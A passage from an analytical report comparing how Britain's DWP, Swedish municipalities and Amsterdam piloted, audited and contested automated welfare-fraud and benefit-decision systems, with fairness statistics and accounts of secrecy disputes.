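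In November 2023 the Australian government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some of them only in principle. The recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. The government opened a consultation on the framework a year later. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with software. The federal technical standard for AI now requires a strategy for phased rollout, but Robodebt was also rolled out in phases. A rule that an agency must publish its legal authority before the first trial would more directly address Robodebt's lack of a legal basis.

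### Britain's model for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance of up to the same amount. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25.

Advances attract fraud because the money goes out quickly. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official to a committee of MPs, recalls an estimate of around 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The department had once required every claimant to attend an appointment before it would pay. It now uses a machine-learning model to choose whom to check. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by Parliament's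 spending auditor, sets out the process:

1. Someone asks for an advance. The software compares the claim with patterns in past cases and calculates the probability that the request is fraudulent.
2. If the score is below a threshold and no other fraud check applies, the department typically pays the same day.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. Some requests in the same queue come from a control group, which includes requests the model scored as low risk.
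4. The caseworker examines the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. The department later uses these outcomes to retrain the model.

This design is much better than Robodebt's. The check comes before any payment, so a mistake delays the payment instead of creating a debt. Hiding the score is also a sensible response to the rubber-stamping that Ben Green found in many human oversight policies, because a caseworker cannot defer to a number she has not seen. The control group lets the department find frauds that the model missed.

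The trial began in 2021–22. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* records that when an MP asked whether the department would publish details of the algorithms on trial, the minister replied that there were no plans to do so. In July 2022 the department's accounts revealed that it was testing such a model and expected soon to use it to stop payments before they went out. The legal charity Public Law Project believed this was the first confirmation that the department was using machine learning to detect fraud (*DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*). According to the National Audit Office, live use had already started that May, so outsiders had little chance to comment during the trial.

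The department then piloted similar models for other risks, including three that look for undeclared self-employed earnings, savings or a live-in partner. These had been in development since 2022–23, but in July 2025 the advances model was still the only one in live use at scale. The tests may have gone badly, or the department may have been careful. Either way, it did not expand on schedule as Australia did.

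### What the fairness analyses found

The first full analysis dates from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities for every characteristic examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department did not publish the analysis, and its annual report said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The Public Law Project later obtained the 11-page document through a freedom of information request.

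The Department for Work and Pensions published its next analysis itself, as *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The analysis compares groups by how often the model flags their requests and how often a caseworker refuses a flagged request. The department treats a refusal as a sign that the referral was correct. A value of 1 means parity with the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
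|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

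The very large figure for people over 65 is based on only 0.1 per cent of the requests, so it matters little. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct only slightly more than half as often as flags for the younger group. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older claimants and decided to retrain it.

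Nationality is a harder case because the model's flags were about as likely to be correct for foreign nationals as for British ones, but it flagged foreign nationals more than twice as often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group makes 10,000 requests and the model flags 100 of the British ones, of which caseworkers refuse 20 and approve 80. The published ratios then imply 227 flags among the foreign nationals, of which caseworkers would refuse about 44 and approve about 183. An honest foreign claimant would therefore be more than twice as likely as an honest British one to have to produce extra evidence. Changing the threshold for everyone at once would not remove the conflict between equally accurate flags and equal burdens on honest claimants, and which of the two matters more is not a statistical question. The department answered it internally, though to its credit it counted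 the nationality gap as a reason to retrain the model.

The department's test for a "good" outcome is also lenient. It calls the result for couples consistent because both of their values are below 1. On the same invented numbers, 10,000 requests from couples would produce 83 flags and 4 refusals, compared with 100 flags and 20 refusals for single people. Honest couples would face about as many unnecessary checks as honest single people (79 compared with 80), although caseworkers would find only a fifth as much fraud among couples. An outside statistician would probably have questioned this disparity.

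The data limit the department's testing in two ways. The department analyses a protected characteristic only if it has answers for at least 70 per cent of the people concerned, and too few of the claimants flagged as high risk had filled in its optional equality form. It could therefore test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, and not sex, race or disability. A reported illness is not the same as a disability in law. The department also counts every refusal as a fraud found. If an honest claimant cannot find the right document and the caseworker refuses her, her case counts as a success for the model and becomes training data for the next version.

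### Whether the model is worth having

The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £4.4 million over three years. The department could not say what the model had cost, because it does not separate that from its other spending on data analysis. Schofield likewise puts the direct savings from around 7,000 refused requests below £5 million.

The department also credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in advances fraud, but the evidence is weak. It estimated this fraud at £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen since the model went live. Schofield explains that the department infers the level of fraud from wider statistics rather than from a random sample of advances. The model's direct savings of about £1.5 million a year would account for only a small part of the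 decline since 2020, and the department introduced other controls over the same period. The model may also deter some people from applying, but nobody has measured that effect.

The department's best result is that a flagged request is 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as one in its control sample. The typical delay for honest claimants was also short, with a median of one day among flagged requests that caseworkers approved. However, the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and a long delay could cause hardship because people ask for an advance when they have run out of money.

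### Targeted Case Reviews and the new selection model

A larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks people who already receive Universal Credit. An agent asks the claimant to send evidence, such as bank statements, within two weeks, and then interviews her by phone. The department can suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. It has picked most of the cases using simple rules, and it chooses some at random.

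The programme is a textbook example of starting small. It opened in February 2022 at one site with seven agents. Two years later it had 3,100 agents at 25 sites, and a contractor then added about 2,600 more. The National Audit Office compares the results with the department's expectations:

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 25,000 | 202,000 | 924,000 |
| Share found incorrect | 32% | 24% | 20% |
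| Share the department expected | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Estimated savings | £14m | £89m | £478m |

The share of reviews that found an error fell and missed its target every year. The programme kept growing because the department's main measure was money saved, and total savings over the three years exceeded the target. The savings figure does not include the time claimants spent on reviews. About 910,000 of the 1.15 million claims reviewed were correct. If each of those claimants spent three hours finding documents and answering questions, which is only a guess, they spent 2.7 million hours in total.

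In 2024–25 the rules also did worse than random selection on one comparison. The department found errors in 24 per cent of the random sample it takes for its annual fraud statistics, but in 20 per cent of targeted reviews. It says the two figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. That objection is fair, and it is a good case for testing the rules against random selection within the reviews themselves.

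IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was also testing a machine learning model to help choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants. The promise that staff will decide covers only part of the problem, because a claimant whom the model picks has to produce her bank statements and risks a suspension before anyone makes a decision about her benefit. If the model's choices determine who gets a review, even a small test is a pilot and not a shadow run.

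The department could easily set up a good test, because it already has the components. It could select one group of claims with the model, one with the existing rules and one at random, without telling agents which was which, as it does for advances. The comparison should include the money saved and the share of honest claimants selected from each group of people. The department could also commit in advance to dropping the model if it did no better than random selection.

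In October 2026 an MP asked ministers how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals proved right, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Ministers gave none of these figures, replying in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The statement may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker and not to an investigator, but a reader who did not know that would conclude that no such model existed.

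### The argument for secrecy, and the reply

The Department for Work and Pensions argues that fraudsters would use any published detail to avoid the checks, and it gave this reason for withholding the 2024 fairness results. Its entry in the government's algorithm register, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared in December 2025, more than three years after the model went live. The entry leaves 17 fields blank under the part of the freedom of information law that protects crime prevention. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, adds that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

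The argument is sound for some of this material. Someone who knew the threshold and the most important inputs could write a request that scored just below it. Even from the fairness tables, a fraudster could learn that the model flags people who report an illness about a third as often as people who don't. But the blank fields include the model's name, its version number and how often the department uses it, and it is hard to see how those would help a fraudster. The department also published the 2025 results in much more detail than the 2024 ones it had refused to release, and it went on using the model.

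The main reply is that an outside reviewer can be shown results that are withheld from the public. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, was willing to receive the fairness results in confidence. The department briefed its members privately in June 2025 and published the new analysis the following month. The committee could not have blocked the model. It could only keep asking in public, and the first results were published 38 months after live use began. The committee's chair, quoted in Trendall's (2026) *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, argues that departments need to be open about these tools because government will fail with them if it loses the public's trust.

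A second confidential review shows how much depends on the reviewer's question. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit, and it can take public bodies to court. It investigated whether the advances model discriminated by nationality, and the department let it see classified material during a site visit. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA closed the matter, satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that the citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage.

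That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the department's own table, in which the model flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. A model can produce such a gap without using nationality if it relies on other details that tend to differ between the two groups. The table combines all foreign nationals, so the IMA may have seen a breakdown showing that Europeans are not affected, but outsiders cannot check. Confidential access allows review without helping fraudsters, but it requires the public to trust the reviewer as well as the department. The obvious remedy is to keep the inputs and the threshold secret and publish the reviewer's questions, the error rates and the reasons for the verdict.

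### What a department can find by itself

Internal staging works for faults that show up in a department's own records, provided somebody is told to look for them. Without a citizen board, British officials measured delays, compared referrals by age and found that their model was treating older claimants badly. It is less clear whether they would have acted without outside pressure. The 2024 analysis also showed disparities, and the department reported no cause for concern. It announced its decision to retrain the model when it published an analysis that MPs had pressed for. Retraining is also routine maintenance, so the timing may be a coincidence.

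The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, concludes that the department has much of what it needs to innovate well, including pilots that it refines before scaling up, but could apply good practice more consistently and needs staff to feel more confident about trying new things. Neither point covers burdens on claimants that the department does not record, which someone can learn about only by asking claimants. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had gone through a Targeted Case Review for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. By then the department had reviewed more than a million claims, although interviewing the first 22 claimants in 2022 would have cost very little.

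Robodebt was a different kind of failure, because government lawyers had identified the central fault before the pilot began and nobody with the authority to stop the scheme acted on their advice. Officials did not need another trial to find the fault. A binding review gate might have helped if the reviewers had been entitled to see the legal advice. Amsterdam opened its welfare model to outside reviewers and ended it after a pilot.

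Testing in stages by the department alone also affects when people object. Few Australians had heard of Robodebt while it was small, and the public outcry came after the mass release, when the government had already budgeted for the savings. In Britain, opposition to the advances model has come mainly from charities, journalists and MPs. A claimant would have trouble finding out that she had reason to object, because the department, for good reasons, hides the source of each referral from its caseworkers. The person handling her request therefore cannot tell her that a model flagged it.

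## Automated social assistance in Swedish municipalities: the same model with and without staff support

Caseworkers in Trelleborg, a municipality of more than 40,000 people in the far south of Sweden, helped to design the software that does part of their job, whereas their British counterparts do not see the model's part in a case. When Kungsbacka, a town 300 kilometres north of Trelleborg, set out to copy it in 2018, most of Kungsbacka's caseworkers resigned. The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears that staff resist less if managers involve them early, partly because Kungsbacka's caseworkers left before the town had begun taking applications online.

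### How the software works

Social assistance is Sweden's last safety net, for people who cannot support themselves in any other way. Municipalities run it, and recipients have to reapply every month, so caseworkers spend much of their time on forms that barely change. Trelleborg's software follows fixed rules and, unlike the British model, does not learn from past cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare management* (2020) describes the process:

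1. A new applicant meets a caseworker in person.
2. Every month after that, the recipient reports income and expenses, usually online.
3. The software compares an online application with the previous month's and with records from seven agencies, such as tax and student loan data.
4. If little has changed, the software makes the decision. If a lot has changed, it stops and sends the application to a caseworker.

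A woman whose rent and income are the same in June as in May can therefore get her money without anyone reading her form. If she has started a part-time job, a caseworker will probably look at the form.

In *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, the main case study of Trelleborg, Ranerup and Henriksen report that caseworkers also continued to judge whether applicants were trying hard enough to find work and to handle refusals themselves. Leaving refusals to caseworkers is a valuable safeguard, because software that can only approve applications may get the amount wrong but will not leave an eligible person with nothing. The safeguard may not have lasted, since AlgorithmWatch later described rules that could lead to approval or refusal.

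By August 2017 the software was helping with about 70 per cent of applications and making 41 per cent of the decisions on those, or roughly 29 per cent of all decisions. Internal documents predicted that this share would grow. Three years later AlgorithmWatch put the share at around a third of repeat applications, which suggests that most people's circumstances were too complicated for the rules.

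### Seven years of changes

Trelleborg began reorganising its social assistance in 2010. It moved the work from social services to its Labour Market Agency, whose staff summoned applicants to a meeting, often the day after they applied. It opened a help desk in 2014 and an online application form in September 2015. In 2016 it tried automated decisions on simpler services, such as security alarms for elderly people, and in spring 2017 it extended them to social assistance. The Social Democrats took power from the Conservatives in 2014 and continued the reorganisation.

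Applicants used to wait about a week for a decision. According to the municipality's report for 2015, 97 per cent got one within a day, before any software was making decisions. Automation later cut the time for simple cases from as much as two days to less than a minute. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from the simpler procedure and the online form.

The municipality also says it now pays out less in assistance. That could mean more people found jobs, the main aim of the reorganisation, but payments also fall when people give up applying, as many did in South Africa in 2022.

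### What the staff contributed

Before automating, the municipality mapped the manual process in detail. Caseworkers took part in designing the software and in monthly follow-up meetings. They could influence how the software worked, but Ranerup and Henriksen mention no right to refuse it, so the caseworkers had advisory power at most on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

There was resistance in Trelleborg too, where some caseworkers objected when the Labour Market Agency took over work they thought belonged in social services. One politician who recalled these objections did not think they had affected anything. The dispute over what the job was for came years before automation, so it was largely over by the time the software arrived. The number of caseworkers handling applications then fell from eleven to three.

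The evidence that staff supported the system is also thin. Ranerup and Henriksen interviewed two politicians, four managers and two caseworkers, and acknowledge that these insiders may have been inclined to view it positively. All eight were still involved, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had left in frustration.

### The resignations in Kungsbacka

AlgorithmWatch reports that 12 of Kungsbacka's 16 social workers left in protest in 2018. A minority later came back. In *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten*, a study of how Sweden's association of local authorities promotes automation, Arnelid (2021) also says that a majority resigned, and that they did so when told the municipality would automate the work.

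Their union's local representative, Inger Grahn, gave AlgorithmWatch two reasons. The first was that the automated part of the model might be illegal. The Local Government Act lets an elected committee delegate decisions to an employee, and this is usually read to exclude computer programs. Trelleborg and its lawyers disagreed. The second was the reorganisation, which moved social assistance to the department responsible for work. Caseworkers feared that a department focused on getting people into jobs would miss other problems, such as a child in difficulty. One caseworker told Swedish Radio that she doubted a robot could assess people individually.

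An inspection gives some support to the second worry. The national health and social care inspectorate, IVO (2020), examined 13 case files after complaints from residents. Six contained no assessment of the applicant's needs, and four had assessments made between 2009 and 2014. None of the six files on families with children covered the children's needs. New applicants normally met a labour market officer instead of the caseworker who decided their claim, and the officer asked about their capacity for work but not about their family or living conditions.

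The municipality had also warned recipients that, once its electronic system was running, it would reject any form not filled in entirely correctly. IVO counted this as one of seven failings, because Swedish law allows people to apply for assistance orally.

IVO did not mention a robot, and the failings do not prove that the departing caseworkers were right about the model. Assessments last updated in 2014 or earlier suggest that the neglect began before the reorganisation. Losing three-quarters of the caseworkers could itself have left files incomplete, and the municipality told IVO about staff turnover in the unit that made the decisions.

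The protest did not stop the reorganisation. Kungsbacka introduced online applications in April 2019. It had not fully automated its decisions by early 2020, but neither had any other municipality except Trelleborg. Caseworkers had no veto, but they could leave, and those who did took with them experience that the town needed whichever model it used.

### Whether early involvement made the difference

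AlgorithmWatch does not say how much Kungsbacka involved its staff before deciding, which one would need to know to test the claim. Arnelid's account suggests the decision came first. In June 2019 the responsible committee told IVO it was working to give the profession more influence, which may mean it had not done enough before.

Even if Kungsbacka consulted nobody, the towns differed in other ways that could explain the resignations. In the master's thesis *Trelleborgsmodellen*, Höglund Rydén (2019) found that cooperation and trust between Trelleborg's politicians and officials had shaped the model.

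| | Trelleborg | Kungsbacka |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Politicians and officials developed their own model | The town adopted another municipality's model |
| Timing | Seven years from the first changes to automated decisions | Staff faced the reorganisation and the prospect of automation together |
| Prior reforms | Help desk and online form in place before automation | No online form until after the resignations |
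| Workload | Software removed some routine work | The remaining staff had to cope with the loss of 12 colleagues |
| Public debate | Automation began with little precedent to argue about | The model was already controversial |

The workload before the changes could matter as much as any of these, but there is no comparable figure for the two towns.

Ordinary turnover further complicates the comparison, because it could account for some of the 12 departures in Kungsbacka. Svensson (2019), in *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part"), interviewed 26 people in ten municipalities, and some described social assistance as a job that people leave after a year or two. At that rate, a team of 16 would lose between 8 and 16 people a year without any protest. But nobody has shown that Kungsbacka's turnover was normally so high, and the reasons its caseworkers gave for leaving go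 beyond routine job changes.

Svensson's interviews are better evidence on staff involvement than the two towns are. Managers repeatedly said it was important to include the whole team early, and several wished they had done more of it. They also said that early involvement exposed staff to uncertainty, and that impatience with slow progress could turn into worry or anger. None of them recalled uncooperative staff. However, some municipalities had made everyone reapply for their jobs, and in others unhappy staff had gradually left, so the apparent cooperation may reflect who stayed rather than the effect of consultation. Five of the nine municipalities Svensson approached in the last recruitment round refused or did not reply, and those with the worst experiences may have been among them.

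Caseworkers were less positive than their managers. Those on project teams felt forgotten for long stretches and then had periods of intense work with the software company. Because recipients apply once a month, staff often had to wait a month to see whether a correction worked. Early versions stopped so often that they created extra work. Some caseworkers did not trust the program, so they kept asking for receipts and bank statements that the process no longer required. Ben Green describes the opposite problem, in which people defer to machines. The caseworkers' distrust may fade as they get used to the software.

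Involving staff early seems likely to help, mainly because they know where the process goes wrong. The Swedish evidence does not establish that it prevents resignations, because the two towns differ in at least four other respects that could also have affected the outcome. A more useful study would compare staff turnover before and after automation in all the municipalities that adopted it, and record when each first consulted its caseworkers and whether it changed anything they objected to.

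### The dispute over Trelleborg's code

Simon Vinge, chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers, asked Trelleborg in June 2018 how its software made decisions. He got no satisfactory answer and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman in September 2019. The municipality then sent him screenshots and a flow chart. Vinge said he still did not know what would lead to a refusal, while Trelleborg said it had provided everything requested. The ombudsman, who can criticise an authority but not punish it, had not replied by autumn 2020.

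The journalist Freddi Ramel got further by requesting the source code under Sweden's freedom of information law. Trelleborg refused, arguing first that the code was not an official document and then that it was a trade secret. An administrative court of appeal ruled against the municipality in early 2020, and Ramel received the code. Swedish law gave outsiders a much stronger right of access than they had in Britain.

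But the code explained little, because nobody could interpret its 136,000 lines of rules with certainty without the data and other programs they worked with. The rules were spread over 127 files, some apparently no longer in use. The code also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently since 2017. Trelleborg had released it without checking for personal data and later reported the leak, according to J++'s *Algorithm investigations*, a list of the articles by the journalists who analysed the code. A page listing the conditions that stop an application or reduce a payment would have answered Vinge's question better, without exposing personal data.

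The union has since turned to preparing its own members for automation. Akademikerförbundet SSR's *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* (2023) ("Your colleague has become an algorithm") is a guide for local representatives whose employers automate tasks or decisions. It suggests questions to ask and advises on what they can influence, which gives caseworkers an option to try before resigning.

### How far the model has spread

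Trelleborg's example attracted a lot of interest, but few municipalities copied it. OECD OPSI, an international observatory of public sector innovation, describes a programme meant to help 14 municipalities develop their own versions by March 2018. Svensson found that only nine completed the programme and only a couple introduced digital decision-making during it.

She also checked all 290 Swedish municipalities in 2019. Of these, 86 accepted online applications for social assistance and 16 used software to process them, including two that were just starting. Only Trelleborg let the software make decisions. Elsewhere, it calculated the benefit and proposed a decision, which a caseworker approved or rejected. Most of the 16 introduced online applications before automating, while a few did both at once. Only one clearly told applicants that it used automation.

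Arnelid cites a count of 17 municipalities using such software at the end of 2019, with more than a hundred planning to follow. That count is seven years old, so the current number is uncertain. The legal obstacle to automated decisions was still in place when Arnelid wrote in 2021.

Research has begun to move from staff reactions to the effects on applicants. Stockholm University's project *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* covers approval rates, variation in decisions, and the consequences for applicants and professionals. Neither Svensson nor Ranerup and Henriksen interviewed applicants, and Trelleborg had involved its caseworkers in the development work but not the people who depended on the payments.

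## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: piloted, reviewed and stopped

Unlike Trelleborg, Amsterdam asked people who live on social assistance about its software before using it. The childcare benefits scandal had already discredited such software in the Netherlands. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay all they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. It singled out 11,000 people for extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Amnesty International (2023) attributes the scandal partly to a discriminatory algorithm used to look for possible fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The number of people wrongly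 accused is uncertain, but common figures include 26,000 families and 35,000 parents. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 had passed a first check. About 20,000 parents received compensation wrongly, according to sources in NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026).

### How Smart Check scored an application

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for social assistance and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from city policy adviser Harry Bodaar in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports,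 MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since recipients have to repay any benefits they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

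The model used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each data point. The curve gives the amount by which each value raises or lowers the risk, and the model adds up these amounts. "Boosting" means that the model builds the curves in many small steps, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

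Suppose the model starts an applicant at −0.40, adds 0.30 because she has had benefits before, 0.25 for her savings and 0.20 for a third address, and subtracts 0.05 for everything else. The total is 0.30, which converts to a risk score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model flags her because the city's threshold was 0.56, the only real figure in this example. An official can see that she would have scored 0.52 and passed without the third address, but not whether having three addresses is a good reason to suspect someone.

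The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, pointed out that if investigators had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies another problem with the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the old process flagged only around 7 per cent of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

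The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* sets out what followed a flag:

1. An enforcement officer checked whether the application really deserved investigation.
2. If it did, another enforcement officer investigated it and gave an opinion.
3. An employee of the income department made the decision.

Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. Amsterdam explained which data had led to the label and trained staff not to rely on it too heavily, whereas Britain hid its score from caseworkers. As in Britain, an honest applicant could still face checks and a delayed payment while waiting for a decision.

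### The advice to stop

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the project. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not approve it. The council advised the city on work and income policy but had no power to block anything.

| When | What happened |
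|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Officials present Smart Check to the Participation Council |
| March 2022 | The Participation Council advises the city to stop |
| May 2022 | The city obtains its first bias results |
| March 2023 | Members of the elected city council learn of the coming pilot |
| April to August 2023 | The city runs the pilot |
| Early November 2023 | Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommends ending the project |
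| Late November 2023 | Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink, in charge of social affairs, stops it |
| February and March 2024 | City council members examine the evaluation |
| 17 April 2024 | The city council agrees with the alderman |

Most of these dates come from openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. The site dates the February discussion to 2023, but the year must be 2024, because the evaluation being discussed came after the pilot. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

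The Participation Council met officials three times. It objected that treating year of birth as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

The 3 per cent argument is stronger against a poor model than against a good one. About 30 in 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A model that found half of them and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the honest applicants would send 15 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones to investigators. But the caseworkers had the same problem. If they flagged about 70 applications in 1,000 and more than half of those flags were wrong, they were already having at least 35 honest people investigated. This part of the dispute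 therefore depended on whether Smart Check would do better than the caseworkers, which nobody knew in March 2022.

The developers responded by reducing the number of variables and removing those that could introduce bias, such as age, but they continued the project. The Participation Council, which had asked for the project to end, withdrew from further discussions.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion in that group". If he was right, their refusal was little evidence of this model's quality, since they would have refused a good one too. But their objection to year of birth was specific, and the developers acted on it. As far as anyone reports, nobody on the expert bodies that approved the project had lived on the benefit in question, and they would not bear the burden of an investigation.

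The elected city council had a much weaker role at this stage than its formal authority suggests. Its members heard about the pilot the month it was due to begin, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, objected that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, the council was two rungs below the benefit recipients, who had seats on an advisory body.

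### The first bias test and the correction

Before the pilot, the city did a shadow run on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged cases to check whether the flags were right.

To judge fairness, the city had to choose a measure. Lighthouse Reports gives figures for the original model that show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
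|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of honest applicants who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but among applicants whose applications did not deserve investigation, those who were not Dutch were more likely to be flagged. Britain's benefit advances model raised a similar conflict. If the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure at once.

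Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It saw the share of flags that were wrong as more a measure of efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it does not protect honest individuals equally. The figures in the table imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others were honest. A model that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group would pass the city's test. Yet an honest Dutch applicant would have a 28 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, and an honest foreign applicant would have a 37 per cent chance.

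On the city's measure, the model in the shadow run was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

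The developers tried to correct the nationality gap by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled that way. A standard version of the method counts each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western people as 1.25 cases. Among Western nationals, it counts each of the 40 labelled worth investigating as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Both groups then have a weighted total of 50 cases labelled worth investigating and 50 that are not, so using addresses or assets as a substitute for nationality improves the model's predictions less.

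After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants in the old data had almost the same share of wrongful flags. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

However, the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did worse after the reweighting. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. De Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, wrote to officials that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

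### What happened in the pilot

The city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the joint investigation, the model flagged more applications than the old process, although the developers had designed it to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying those that deserved scrutiny. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners.

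The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

Part of the disagreement about false positives may come from confusing their number with their proportion. For example, if 55 of the old method's 100 flags were wrong and 70 of the model's 130 were wrong, the proportion of wrong flags would fall from 55 to 54 per cent, but 15 more honest people would face an investigation. One of the pilot's goals was a lower proportion, so the city may have meant that. But its summary refers to the number, and a fall in the number is hard to reconcile with the model flagging more applications and being right about as often as the old method.

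The comparison with caseworkers is also doubtful. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes in its technical account that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register's description is closer to the Lighthouse version. It has an officer checking the model's label afterwards, which is not an independent comparison because the officer had already seen the label.

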